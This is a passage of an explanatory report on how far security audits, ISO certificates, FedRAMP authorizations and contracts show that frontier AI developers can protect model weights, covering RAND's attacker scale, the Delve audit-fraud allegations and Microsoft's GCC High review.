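# What security certifications, government authorizations and defense contracts show about the security of AI developers

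## What certificates, authorizations and contracts are, and how they can count as evidence

Security credentials are the audit reports, certificates, government authorizations and contracts that a company can cite as evidence of how well it protects its systems. Software companies of every kind collect them. They matter more at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, because those companies publish little about their defenses and outsiders have little other evidence.

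The asset at stake is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The cost of the training run that produces them is approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, but they can be stolen by anyone who gains access to a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, explains that building an equivalent model requires computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the finished model. The developer then can't monitor or restrict what the thief does with it.

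(Taking the weights is not the same as distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe that practice in a joint advisory of September 2026, which names six Chinese firms. Distillers send queries through the product's front door, so a well-guarded weight file does not stop them.)

Outsiders want to know whether a developer could protect its weights from theft, and the answer depends on the attacker. Baseline controls may be enough against a hobbyist. These are the ordinary measures of any well-run company, such as multi-factor login, logging, patching and access reviews. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how attackers might steal a developer's design know-how. The experts judged that even the least capable attackers could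 exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and careless staff, mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. A state attacker, meaning a hacking or espionage operation that a government runs or backs, can do far more than exploit such weaknesses.

Direct evidence of a developer's security is scarce, partly because developers are secretive and partly because, as RAND accepts, they cannot responsibly share some security information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) holds that many key details should often stay confidential, and argues for independent auditors who would examine them in private and publish their conclusions. The lack of a known theft is also weak evidence that a developer's defenses are strong. The developer may have lost its weights without noticing, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks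 they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND's report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and matches each category to a Security Level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker category | Rough size of the operation | Matching Security Level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
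| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
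| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Each category describes a kind of operation, and the same country can mount operations in more than one category. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, and it reserves OC5 for operations against the few targets they care about most. Whether a developer could resist a state therefore depends on how badly the state wants the weights. A developer at SL4 might withstand a foreign intelligence service's routine operations but not the operation the same service would mount if obtaining the weights became a national priority.

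The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also put in place everything from SL1 to SL3. The wording softens at the top, from "likely" to "could plausibly", because in 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. The scale also rests on expert judgment, drawn from interviews with about thirty specialists, and is fairly reliable for the lower levels but more tentative for the upper ones. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

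RAND describes its security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it awards no certificate for reaching one. Instead, the public has promises and leaks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments on weight security in 11 published company policies, but these commitments don't show how secure the weights are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that calls its own security levels "generally aligned" with RAND's and explains that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. It is much harder for an outsider to check alignment with a goal than to check whether a measure exists.

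*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a leak reported by the Financial Times on December 4, 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. AI Frontiers had earlier called it impossible to say exactly which level each company meets.

### Four kinds of credential

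The four main kinds of credential differ in who makes the decision, what that person examines and whom the decision is meant to protect. People often confuse them, for example by calling a company "SOC 2 certified" on a sales page.

An attestation report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's own description of its controls. The best-known kind is SOC 2, which an independent firm of certified public accountants issues using criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). The evidence is the company's description and the auditor's checks of the controls in it. The reports are written for customers and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, are meant to help users judge the risks of a service they have outsourced. Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report* notes that the company may share a SOC 2 report only with customers,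 prospects and business partners, so a member of the public who worries about stolen weights usually can't read it.

The international standards organization ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. For information security, the usual standard is ISO 27001, which covers a company's management system, meaning how it finds and handles its risks. ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A separate certification body audits the company and decides whether to certify it. That body may itself be accredited, which means that an independent party has checked it, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains. Accreditation is common but optional, so two certificates for the same standard can reflect different amounts of scrutiny. The certification decision mainly serves customers and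 business partners.

In an authorization, government officials decide that a named cloud service may handle government data up to a stated sensitivity. The main US civilian program is FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services for federal agencies. Officials typically rely on the provider's security documents and an assessment of its controls against a government list. The purpose is to protect the government's data. Authorization helps protect the provider's own secrets, including model weights, only if they are kept in the reviewed systems or depend on the same controls.

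A contract is a purchase in which contracting officials choose a supplier based on what it can deliver, its price and its terms, with the aim of getting something that works. The contract may also require the supplier to follow certain security rules or to use staff with a clearance, which is a government finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. But a requirement doesn't show that the supplier has met it, and a signed contract on its own shows only that the buyer was willing to go ahead.

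These four decisions protect customers' data, government data and the buyer's money. A credential can still be indirect evidence about the safety of the weights, because the same login system or security team may guard both the data and the weights. The strength of that evidence has to be judged case by case.

### When a credential is evidence

A credential is evidence for a claim only so far as a company is likelier to hold it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. In terms of odds:

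*odds after = odds before × (share of companies holding the credential if the claim is true ÷ share holding it if the claim is false)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the credential changes nothing, however much it cost to earn.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much the results can differ. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers could keep their weights from a state attacker, and that 99% of those 200 hold some credential, as do 95% of the other 800. Then 198 resistant developers and 760 non-resistant ones hold a credential. The chance that a randomly chosen holder is resistant is 198 out of 958, or about 20.7%, which is less than one percentage point above the 20% for all developers.

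The same calculation can be done for whether a company's baseline controls work. Suppose that 60% of the 1,000 companies have working controls, and that 90% of those hold the credential, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 540 companies with working controls hold it, as do 120 without. A random holder has about an 82% chance (540 out of 660) of having working controls, up from 60% for the whole group. The credential can therefore be good evidence that ordinary controls work and still be close to worthless as evidence that a company can keep out spies. People who speak loosely of "certified" companies often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

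The final estimate depends largely on the starting figure, here 20%, but the credential changes the estimate only slightly whatever the starting figure is. Someone who starts at 5% ends at 5.2%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 51%. People who disagree about how secure developers are can therefore still agree that such a credential should hardly change their estimates.

The absence of a credential that nearly everyone holds can be more informative than its presence. In the first example, 42 companies lack the credential and only 2 of them are resistant, so its absence cuts the estimate from 20% to about 5%. This makes sense because a company able to hold off an intelligence service would rarely fail an ordinary audit. A real company might also lack a credential because no customer had asked for it, which would weaken the inference. Rarity alone does not make a credential good evidence,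 but a rare credential can have a high ratio. If 5% of resistant companies and 1% of the others held one, the estimate for a holder would rise from 20% to about 56%, even though most resistant companies would lack it.

Several credentials together are also weaker evidence than they appear when listed on a website. Three independent credentials, each with the ratio from the first example, would raise a probability of 20% to only about 22%. The increase would be even smaller if the three assessors looked at the same controls, because the later audits would partly repeat the first.

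Nobody has measured these shares for real developers, so we have to estimate them from how each credential works. It helps to ask what the assessment covered, which attacker the assessor assumed, and how thoroughly the assessor looked. Each answer helps us estimate the most important share, which is the share of insecure companies that would obtain the credential anyway.

The assessment scope is the set of systems, people and data that the assessor examined. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service that customers query, and copies running on a customer's premises. An audit of the public service may not cover the other four. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops as well as in data centers. RAND warns that a less secure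 copy lets a thief succeed even when the other defenses are comprehensive. If the assessor did not examine the places where the weights are kept, companies that guard them badly will pass about as often as companies that guard them well, and the ratio falls toward 1.

The standard for passing a security assessment depends on which attackers it assumes. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it described the accompanying security measures as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. An assessor could find that all of those measures work as intended and still learn little about whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. Stronger attackers can use different methods, as well as being better at the same ones. Of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND identified, eight were likely out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company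 that plans only for criminals has no particular reason to block those eight.

Assessments vary widely in depth, from reading a policy, to sampling records to see whether staff follow it, to hiring skilled people to try to steal the weights. The assessor's access matters as much as effort. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments behind the Financial Times report without access to the company's internal systems. A deeper assessment can make a credential much stronger evidence. If a tougher assessor in the first invented example passed only half of the non-resistant companies instead of 95%, and the same 198 resistant companies still passed, the credential would raise the estimated chance that a company is resistant from 20% to about 33%.

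## Private audits: SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

In both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, the company chooses which systems are audited, lists the controls and hires the auditor, so it largely determines how deep the audit goes. SOC 2 auditors check whether the company's controls match its own description of them, while ISO 27001 auditors check whether the company has a sound process for deciding which controls it needs.

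### How a SOC 2 examination works

Management first chooses the system that the accountants will examine, usually a product and the servers, staff and procedures behind it. Management then writes a description of the system and a list of its controls. A control is a specific measure that someone can check, such as a rule that a manager must approve each new account on the company's main servers.

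The accountants judge these controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every examination includes security, and management decides which of the others to add, according to Moss Adams' *A Guide for Navigating SOC 2 and Trust Services Criteria*. The confidentiality category applies to whatever information the company has designated as confidential, so a developer could include its model weights or only its customers' data.

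The criteria are goals, and companies can largely choose how to meet them. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", suggestions about what to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion. One company might require a physical security key for every login while another accepts a code from a phone app, and both could pass.

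The accountants then test the controls by interviewing staff, looking at settings and inspecting records. When a control operates hundreds of times a year, they usually check a sample, which tends to catch common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If staff skip the required approval for 5% of new accounts, an auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.95²⁵). If staff skip it for only one account in 1,000, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Most customers could tolerate such a rare lapse, but a patient attacker might need only one unapproved account.

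CPA Practice Advisor (2017) describes two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls. In a Type 2 report, they also give an opinion on whether the controls worked in practice over a period, often between three months and a year. Type 2 is much better evidence because a company can write a good rule quickly, but to pass a Type 2 examination its staff have to follow the rule for months and keep records that prove they did.

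When a test shows that a control failed, the accountants record an exception. They can still give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions if the controls materially meet the criteria, so a customer who reads only the opinion may miss failures that appear in the test results. Some controls also go untested because nothing triggered them. If a company had no security incidents during the period, the accountants can't see how its staff would handle one, and they should note this next to the control.

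The report may also leave out other companies on which the system depends. If management "carves out" a subcontractor, such as a cloud provider, the description mentions it, but the accountants do not test its controls. The practice is common enough that AICPA has a template for it, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, which also allows for controls that the company expects its subcontractors and customers to operate.

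Carve-outs matter for frontier developers because these companies rent much of their computing power. Anthropic, for example, has announced a deal with SpaceX for computing capacity. If a developer's SOC 2 report carves out the owner of a data center, the reader needs a second report to learn about the guards, hardware and staff there.

A SOC 2 report can contain diagrams of the company's network, and it lists each control with the accountants' tests and results. That detail would help attackers as well as customers, which is a good reason to keep the report confidential. The SOC 3 report, a shorter document for the general public, contains a statement by management, a brief description of the system and the accountants' opinion, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An outsider can learn from it that the company passed, but little about how hard the tests were.

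### How ISO 27001 certification works

A company that wants an ISO 27001 certificate first chooses the scope of its information security management system. In a risk assessment, it then lists the ways someone could steal, alter or block access to information within that scope, and estimates how likely each is and how much harm it would do. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

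For each risk above that limit, the company decides what to do and picks controls. It has to check its choices against a catalog at the back of the standard, in case it has overlooked anything important. The current catalog has 93 controls, of which 37 are organizational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological, according to RedOps Cyber Intelligence's *ISO 27001*. In a Statement of Applicability, the company lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why, states whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any others in the catalog.

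A company can also accept a risk and still get its certificate. For example, a developer's risk assessment might include a foreign intelligence service bribing a researcher to copy the weights. The developer might rate this as unlikely and find that the best defense, stopping researchers from handling the weights directly, would slow its work. The manager responsible for the risk could then sign a document accepting it.

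An auditor will check that the developer followed its own method, that the right manager signed and that the paperwork is consistent. The auditor could object if the developer had never considered insiders. But the standard lets the developer decide how much risk it can tolerate, so a company that has decided not to defend itself against spies can still meet the standard in full. This is reasonable when the company bears the loss, but less reassuring when the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model.

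The certification audit has two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. A certificate lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit every year and a full renewal at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026). Customers can ask whether the certifier is accredited.

Unlike a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate is short and often public, and its most informative part is usually the sentence on scope. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Bluescape is "limited to" the management system supporting particular activities. BARR Certifications' (2026) certificate for another software company, Open iT, has a broader scope that includes business processes, networks and software development. It also refers to version 1.0 of the company's Statement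 of Applicability, dated December 11, 2025. A reader without that statement can't tell which controls the company left out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated on July 28, lists eight business products. Six are in scope for all three of the company's main business audits: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. The other two, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a platform for voice and chat agents), are each in scope for two of the three. The list doesn't include any training clusters, research systems or consumer versions of ChatGPT.

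According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and includes four of the five SOC 2 categories, all but processing integrity. Only people with an account can read the report, but the ISO 27001 certificate is public.

Anthropic lists its credentials in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The article does not give the exact scope of each audit and refers readers to the company's trust portal. Anthropic also has an ISO 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI, not how it protects models from theft.

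The table covers only these two developers and implies nothing about what Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral hold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, for July 2025 to June 2026 | Type 1 and Type 2; the help article gives no period |
| ISO 27001 | Yes, with a public certificate | Yes; the help article refers readers to the trust portal |
| Products in scope | API, Codex, four versions of ChatGPT for organizations; ChatGPT Business and Presence are in scope for two of the three business audits | The help article concerns commercial products, including Claude for Work and the API, but gives no product-by-product scope |
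| Training clusters or research systems named | None in the product list | None in the help article |
| What the public lists do not reveal | Exceptions, carve-outs and whether the auditors examined the storage of weights | The same, along with the exact scope of each audit |

An audit that covers a list of products may still include access to the model's weights, because a developer has to load a copy of them onto the servers that answer customers' queries. OpenAI states that an independent auditor evaluated the infrastructure supporting its API and business products, so the auditor may have tested who can log in to the machines that hold those copies.

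But the public service is only one of the five settings where RAND thinks developers need to protect weights. Neither company's public list indicates that auditors examined the clusters where it trains models or the systems its researchers use. Some of the audit evidence might also apply to those systems, for instance if researchers log in through the same system as the staff who run the API. The two companies' lists are also too similar to help an outsider decide which company is more secure.

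### What the audits are good for

These audits do provide a check by an outsider. In a Type 2 examination, the accountants ask for records showing that managers reviewed who had access to what, that the company kept logs, that someone approved software changes before release, and that staff followed a plan when something went wrong. Busy companies easily neglect such dull tasks, and the prospect of another audit next year gives them a reason to keep doing them.

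Regular access reviews help protect model weights as well as customers' data. Companies use them to find old accounts that nobody closed, which a criminal or a spy could use to break in.

OpenAI relies on audits of this kind when it is the customer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires suppliers to have an independent auditor review their controls at least once a year, and gives SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 as examples. Suppliers of online services must also hire outsiders every year to try to break into those services, the rest of their internet-facing systems and their internal network. OpenAI reserves the right to inspect a supplier's records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. These additional requirements suggest that OpenAI does not consider a SOC 2 report sufficient on its own.

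Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type 2 report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". It covers particular controls over a limited period.

### The allegations against Delve

Even this modest value depends on the auditor having done the work. In 2026 a whistleblower alleged that for hundreds of companies nobody had.

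Delve sells software that is supposed to get companies through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits quickly. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On March 18, 2026, a whistleblower who uses the name DeepDelver and claims to work for a former Delve customer published accusations of fraud against the company, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*. Delve denies the accusations, and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that they were unproven.

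*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had seen a customer's evidence, and that the audit firms then simply signed. If that is true, it breaks the most basic rule of an attestation, that the people who help a company set up its controls can't also vouch for them.

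The evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of files, including 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found that 493 of the reports contained the same sentence about software that scans staff computers. The companies may have started from the same template, and Delve maintains that templates are normal in its industry.

The test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same results in every one, including the same missing word in a sentence about security incidents. In all 259, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about two in a million (0.95²⁵⁹, treating the companies as independent).

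Delve described the files to its customers as drafts, so the identical results could have been placeholders for the auditors to replace. DeepDelver says the auditors did not replace them. In the example given, the final report differed from the draft only by the auditor's digital signature, and DeepDelver claims that the other companies' reports follow the same pattern. Comparing more final reports with their drafts and asking the audit firms for their test records can settle this.

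According to IANS, Delve has also argued that it does not issue audit reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik calls the posts a mixture of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. Kaushik believes that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretenses, stole the spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign. That may be true, but how the reports leaked does not explain why their test results match.

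In the same response, Delve apologized for falling short of its own standards. It offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation involved in the auditors' work. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, quietly dropped it, according to The Tech.

### Who pays the auditor

Whatever the truth about Delve, private audits have a weakness. The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, while the people who rely on the report have no say in the choice. A company that mainly wants to close a sale has reason to look for an audit that is quick, cheap and certain to end well. DeepDelver says Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 when the customer considered a competitor, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) at no extra charge.

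Customers could correct for this by reading reports carefully and rejecting poor ones. According to DeepDelver, some pressed for proof, but quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Customers like that give careful auditors little reward for their extra work.

Carl Mayes, a vice president at the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, warns in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms and don't apply their own judgment. The AICPA now tells reviewers that a firm has not followed professional standards if it produces identical reports, risk assessments and tests instead of tailoring its work to each client.

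Those reviewers are other accountants who inspect a firm's work, normally once every three years, as AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains. A reviewer often can't spot copied work from one SOC 2 file, so they may now select about five and compare them where the risk seems high. This should make it harder to sell the same report hundreds of times. It will do less about new firms, which can operate for a while before their first review, as Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out.

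In the previous section's invented example, 60% of companies had working controls, and holding the credential raised the probability to 82%. Now suppose that one company in five, whatever the state of its controls, hires an auditor who passes everybody. The probability for a holder falls to about 76%, so the credential is still some evidence of working controls on average. If a company is known to have used such an auditor, its credential provides no evidence and the probability returns to 60%. A customer who has a SOC 2 report should therefore look up the firm that signed it. Members of the public usually can't, because a developer's list of credentials may not name the firm.

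### Suppliers to AI developers

The best-documented link between Delve and the frontier developers is through the developers' suppliers. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to different AI models, had used Delve for its security certifications. In March 2026, hackers planted malware in LiteLLM's code. One victim was Mercor, a startup that provides training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

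The attack exposed customer data and information about AI training, and Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). None of these accounts mentions stolen model weights. LiteLLM later told reporters that it was leaving Delve and would get new certifications. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that a security incident at the startup Context AI, another Delve customer, led to a breach at the web hosting company Vercel.

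The evidence does not show that poor audits caused these breaches. A SOC 2 auditor is supposed to look at how a company manages the outside software it uses, but TechCrunch notes that malware can still get past a company with good policies. Two incidents among Delve's hundreds of customers are also weak evidence unless we know how often similar companies get hacked.

More worryingly, a bad report could mislead companies further up the supply chain. OpenAI requires its suppliers to assess the security of their own suppliers before taking them on, and a SOC 2 report is a common way to pass such an assessment. If the auditor tested nothing, both the supplier that accepted the report and the AI developer that relies on that supplier may wrongly believe that security was checked.

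## Federal review of cloud services: FedRAMP authorizations

A company can largely choose its own controls for a SOC 2 report, but if it wants to sell a cloud service to US federal agencies, the government decides what to check and federal officials read the evidence. This review is run through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the Obama administration created after telling agencies in 2011 to move to the cloud, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, even when another agency had just vetted the same one. FedRAMP lets agencies share a single review.

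FedRAMP replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" on May 4, 2026, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people had taken an authorization to be a "blanket risk acceptance" for the whole federal government. An authorization meant only that a service had completed FedRAMP's process, and each agency still has to decide whether the service is safe enough for its own data. The legal status is the same under either name.

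### The older route

FedRAMP calls its older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalog of security controls. Most services have taken this route. In November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace listed 557 certified services, of which 37 had used the newer route.

The provider first chooses an impact level (Low, Moderate or High) based on how much harm the government would suffer if someone leaked, altered or blocked access to the government's data. At High, a leak could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. The level doesn't depend on the value of anything else on the provider's servers, so a developer could run a Low service on its most valuable model.

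The impact level determines the baseline, the minimum list of controls from SP 800-53. FedRAMP's current rules (2026) list 155 controls for Low and 322 for Moderate. The Low baseline already includes multi-factor login, penetration tests and training on insider threats. Moderate also requires providers to limit each person's access to what the job needs, hold exercises in which a team plays the attacker, and analyze network traffic for signs that someone is secretly copying data out. These measures could also help protect model weights if the provider applies them to the machines that hold the weights. How well they would work depends on the kind of attacker the baselines are designed for, which a later section discusses.

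Next, the provider hires an outside assessor approved by FedRAMP to test the controls and write a report. A federal agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. If the agency's officials accept the risk, they sign an authorization to operate, a letter that allows their own agency to use the service. FedRAMP's staff then review the whole package and decide whether to approve it for other agencies to reuse.

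The provider also has to show that its controls keep working. Under the traditional rules, it scanned its systems for known flaws every month, kept a list of unfixed weaknesses with plans for fixing them, and brought an assessor back every year. FedRAMP has now abolished those plans because providers mostly used them to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. It has also dropped most of the specific values it had set within the controls, and expects providers to set their own.

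FedRAMP (2025) says it was "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. It had authorized only a little more than 350 services in 13 years.

ProPublica's 2026 investigation of a Microsoft product found breakdowns at every stage of the FedRAMP process. An assessor, an agency and FedRAMP are all supposed to examine the same service, which should make it hard for a badly protected one to be authorized.

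### How Microsoft's GCC High got through

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email and the Teams chat program, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, after an assessor's review and its own, and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the package that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Without that information, they couldn't tell whether someone who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft objected that drawing the diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone.

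Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't explain where on the route encryption began and ended. Members of the review team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process. Microsoft would have to start over to get an authorization.

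By then it was hard for FedRAMP to reject GCC High, because agencies could use it during the review and it had spread through the government and the defense industry. Microsoft and the Justice Department both pressed FedRAMP to approve it. In the summer of 2024 a new director restarted the review with a new team, which got through only two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

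FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024, almost five years after receiving the package. The main reason in the team's summary was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

The outside assessors don't seem to have been much of a safeguard. Microsoft hired and paid both, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms admitted privately that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft to do a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise concerns privately, since they might not want to put bad news in a report their client would read. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's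 questions.

The agencies also had incomplete information about who had access. In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from a ProPublica story that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service the department's sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, although the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice in government systems.

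Microsoft stands by its products and told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the authorization. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, conceded that the company's drawings always lacked something, but blamed the government for having no standard for them. His complaint is reasonable for the early part of the review but less convincing for the later years, because FedRAMP had by then given Microsoft a template.

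The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It defended the program in general, pointing to "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms", and denied that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. It also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. But according to ProPublica, agencies often lack the staff to study that information, so in practice many rely on the listing.

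Much of this account comes from former reviewers who spoke anonymously, though internal emails, minutes and reports support the main points. It shows that FedRAMP approved GCC High without knowing how well the service protected data. It doesn't establish that GCC High is insecure or that anyone has broken into it. Once refusing a product would harm the government too much, a weak product will pass about as often as a strong one, and authorization is no longer evidence of security. ProPublica calls the decision highly unusual, so this probably doesn't describe most authorizations, but it is more of a concern for products that agencies already depend on.

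FedRAMP also has few employees to challenge a reluctant company. After cuts by the Trump administration, it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. If staffing has not changed, it has about one employee for every 23 of the 557 certified services. People who have worked for the program told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

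### The newer route, 20x

The GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Providers on the older route mostly write documents about their controls, while those on 20x mostly supply measurements, with software collecting as many of these as possible.

The measurements concern Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service does. FedRAMP (2025) published the first list, for Low services, in May of that year. It had 51 items in ten groups. One required all users to log in with methods that are hard to intercept or impersonate. Others covered limits on network traffic, tamper-resistant logs and backups.

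Automated validation means that software checks an indicator repeatedly. For the login indicator, a script could read the settings of every account each night and flag any that accept a password alone. A SOC 2 auditor who samples accounts can easily miss a rare lapse, but the script would find it the same night. However, the script can find only the problems its author thought of, so it will not detect that a spy has bribed an employee whose account is configured perfectly.

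A provider on the 20x route doesn't need an agency to sponsor it, because FedRAMP makes the decision. This removes one of the problems in the GCC High case, where an agency had deployed the product before FedRAMP reviewed it. But the provider still hires its own assessor. FedRAMP tells assessors in its guidance to stay independent enough to challenge the provider's claims and to report disagreements plainly.

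FedRAMP tested 20x in pilots before issuing full rules in June 2026. The same rules replaced the impact levels with four classes.

| Class | Older name | Automated checks under 20x | Record of past results under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; closest to "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | At least one per indicator recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | At least two per indicator required | At least 6 months required |
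| D | High | At least four per indicator required | At least 18 months required |

New services may need time to build such a record, so FedRAMP accepts them if they can collect one. The 20x route for Class D was still in pilot in late 2026. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026), but existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. Buyers will therefore see both Rev5 and 20x certifications for years.

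FedRAMP's guide to its new class labels says that they indicate how much information the provider has supplied, not the "security level" of the product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes the classes as levels of security. FedRAMP's account slightly understates the difference between classes, since a higher class also comes with a longer list of Rev5 controls. Still, a Class B service could be better protected than a Class D service whose provider has simply produced more evidence.

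Class A deserves particular caution because it can rest on a private audit. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months if it also meets a short list of FedRAMP's own rules, including seven indicators. A further check by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional. A federal label could now hide poor work by the auditors. FedRAMP does require the complete report and proof of the audit engagement, so its staff have some chance of noticing a copied report.

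### Did the indicators become optional?

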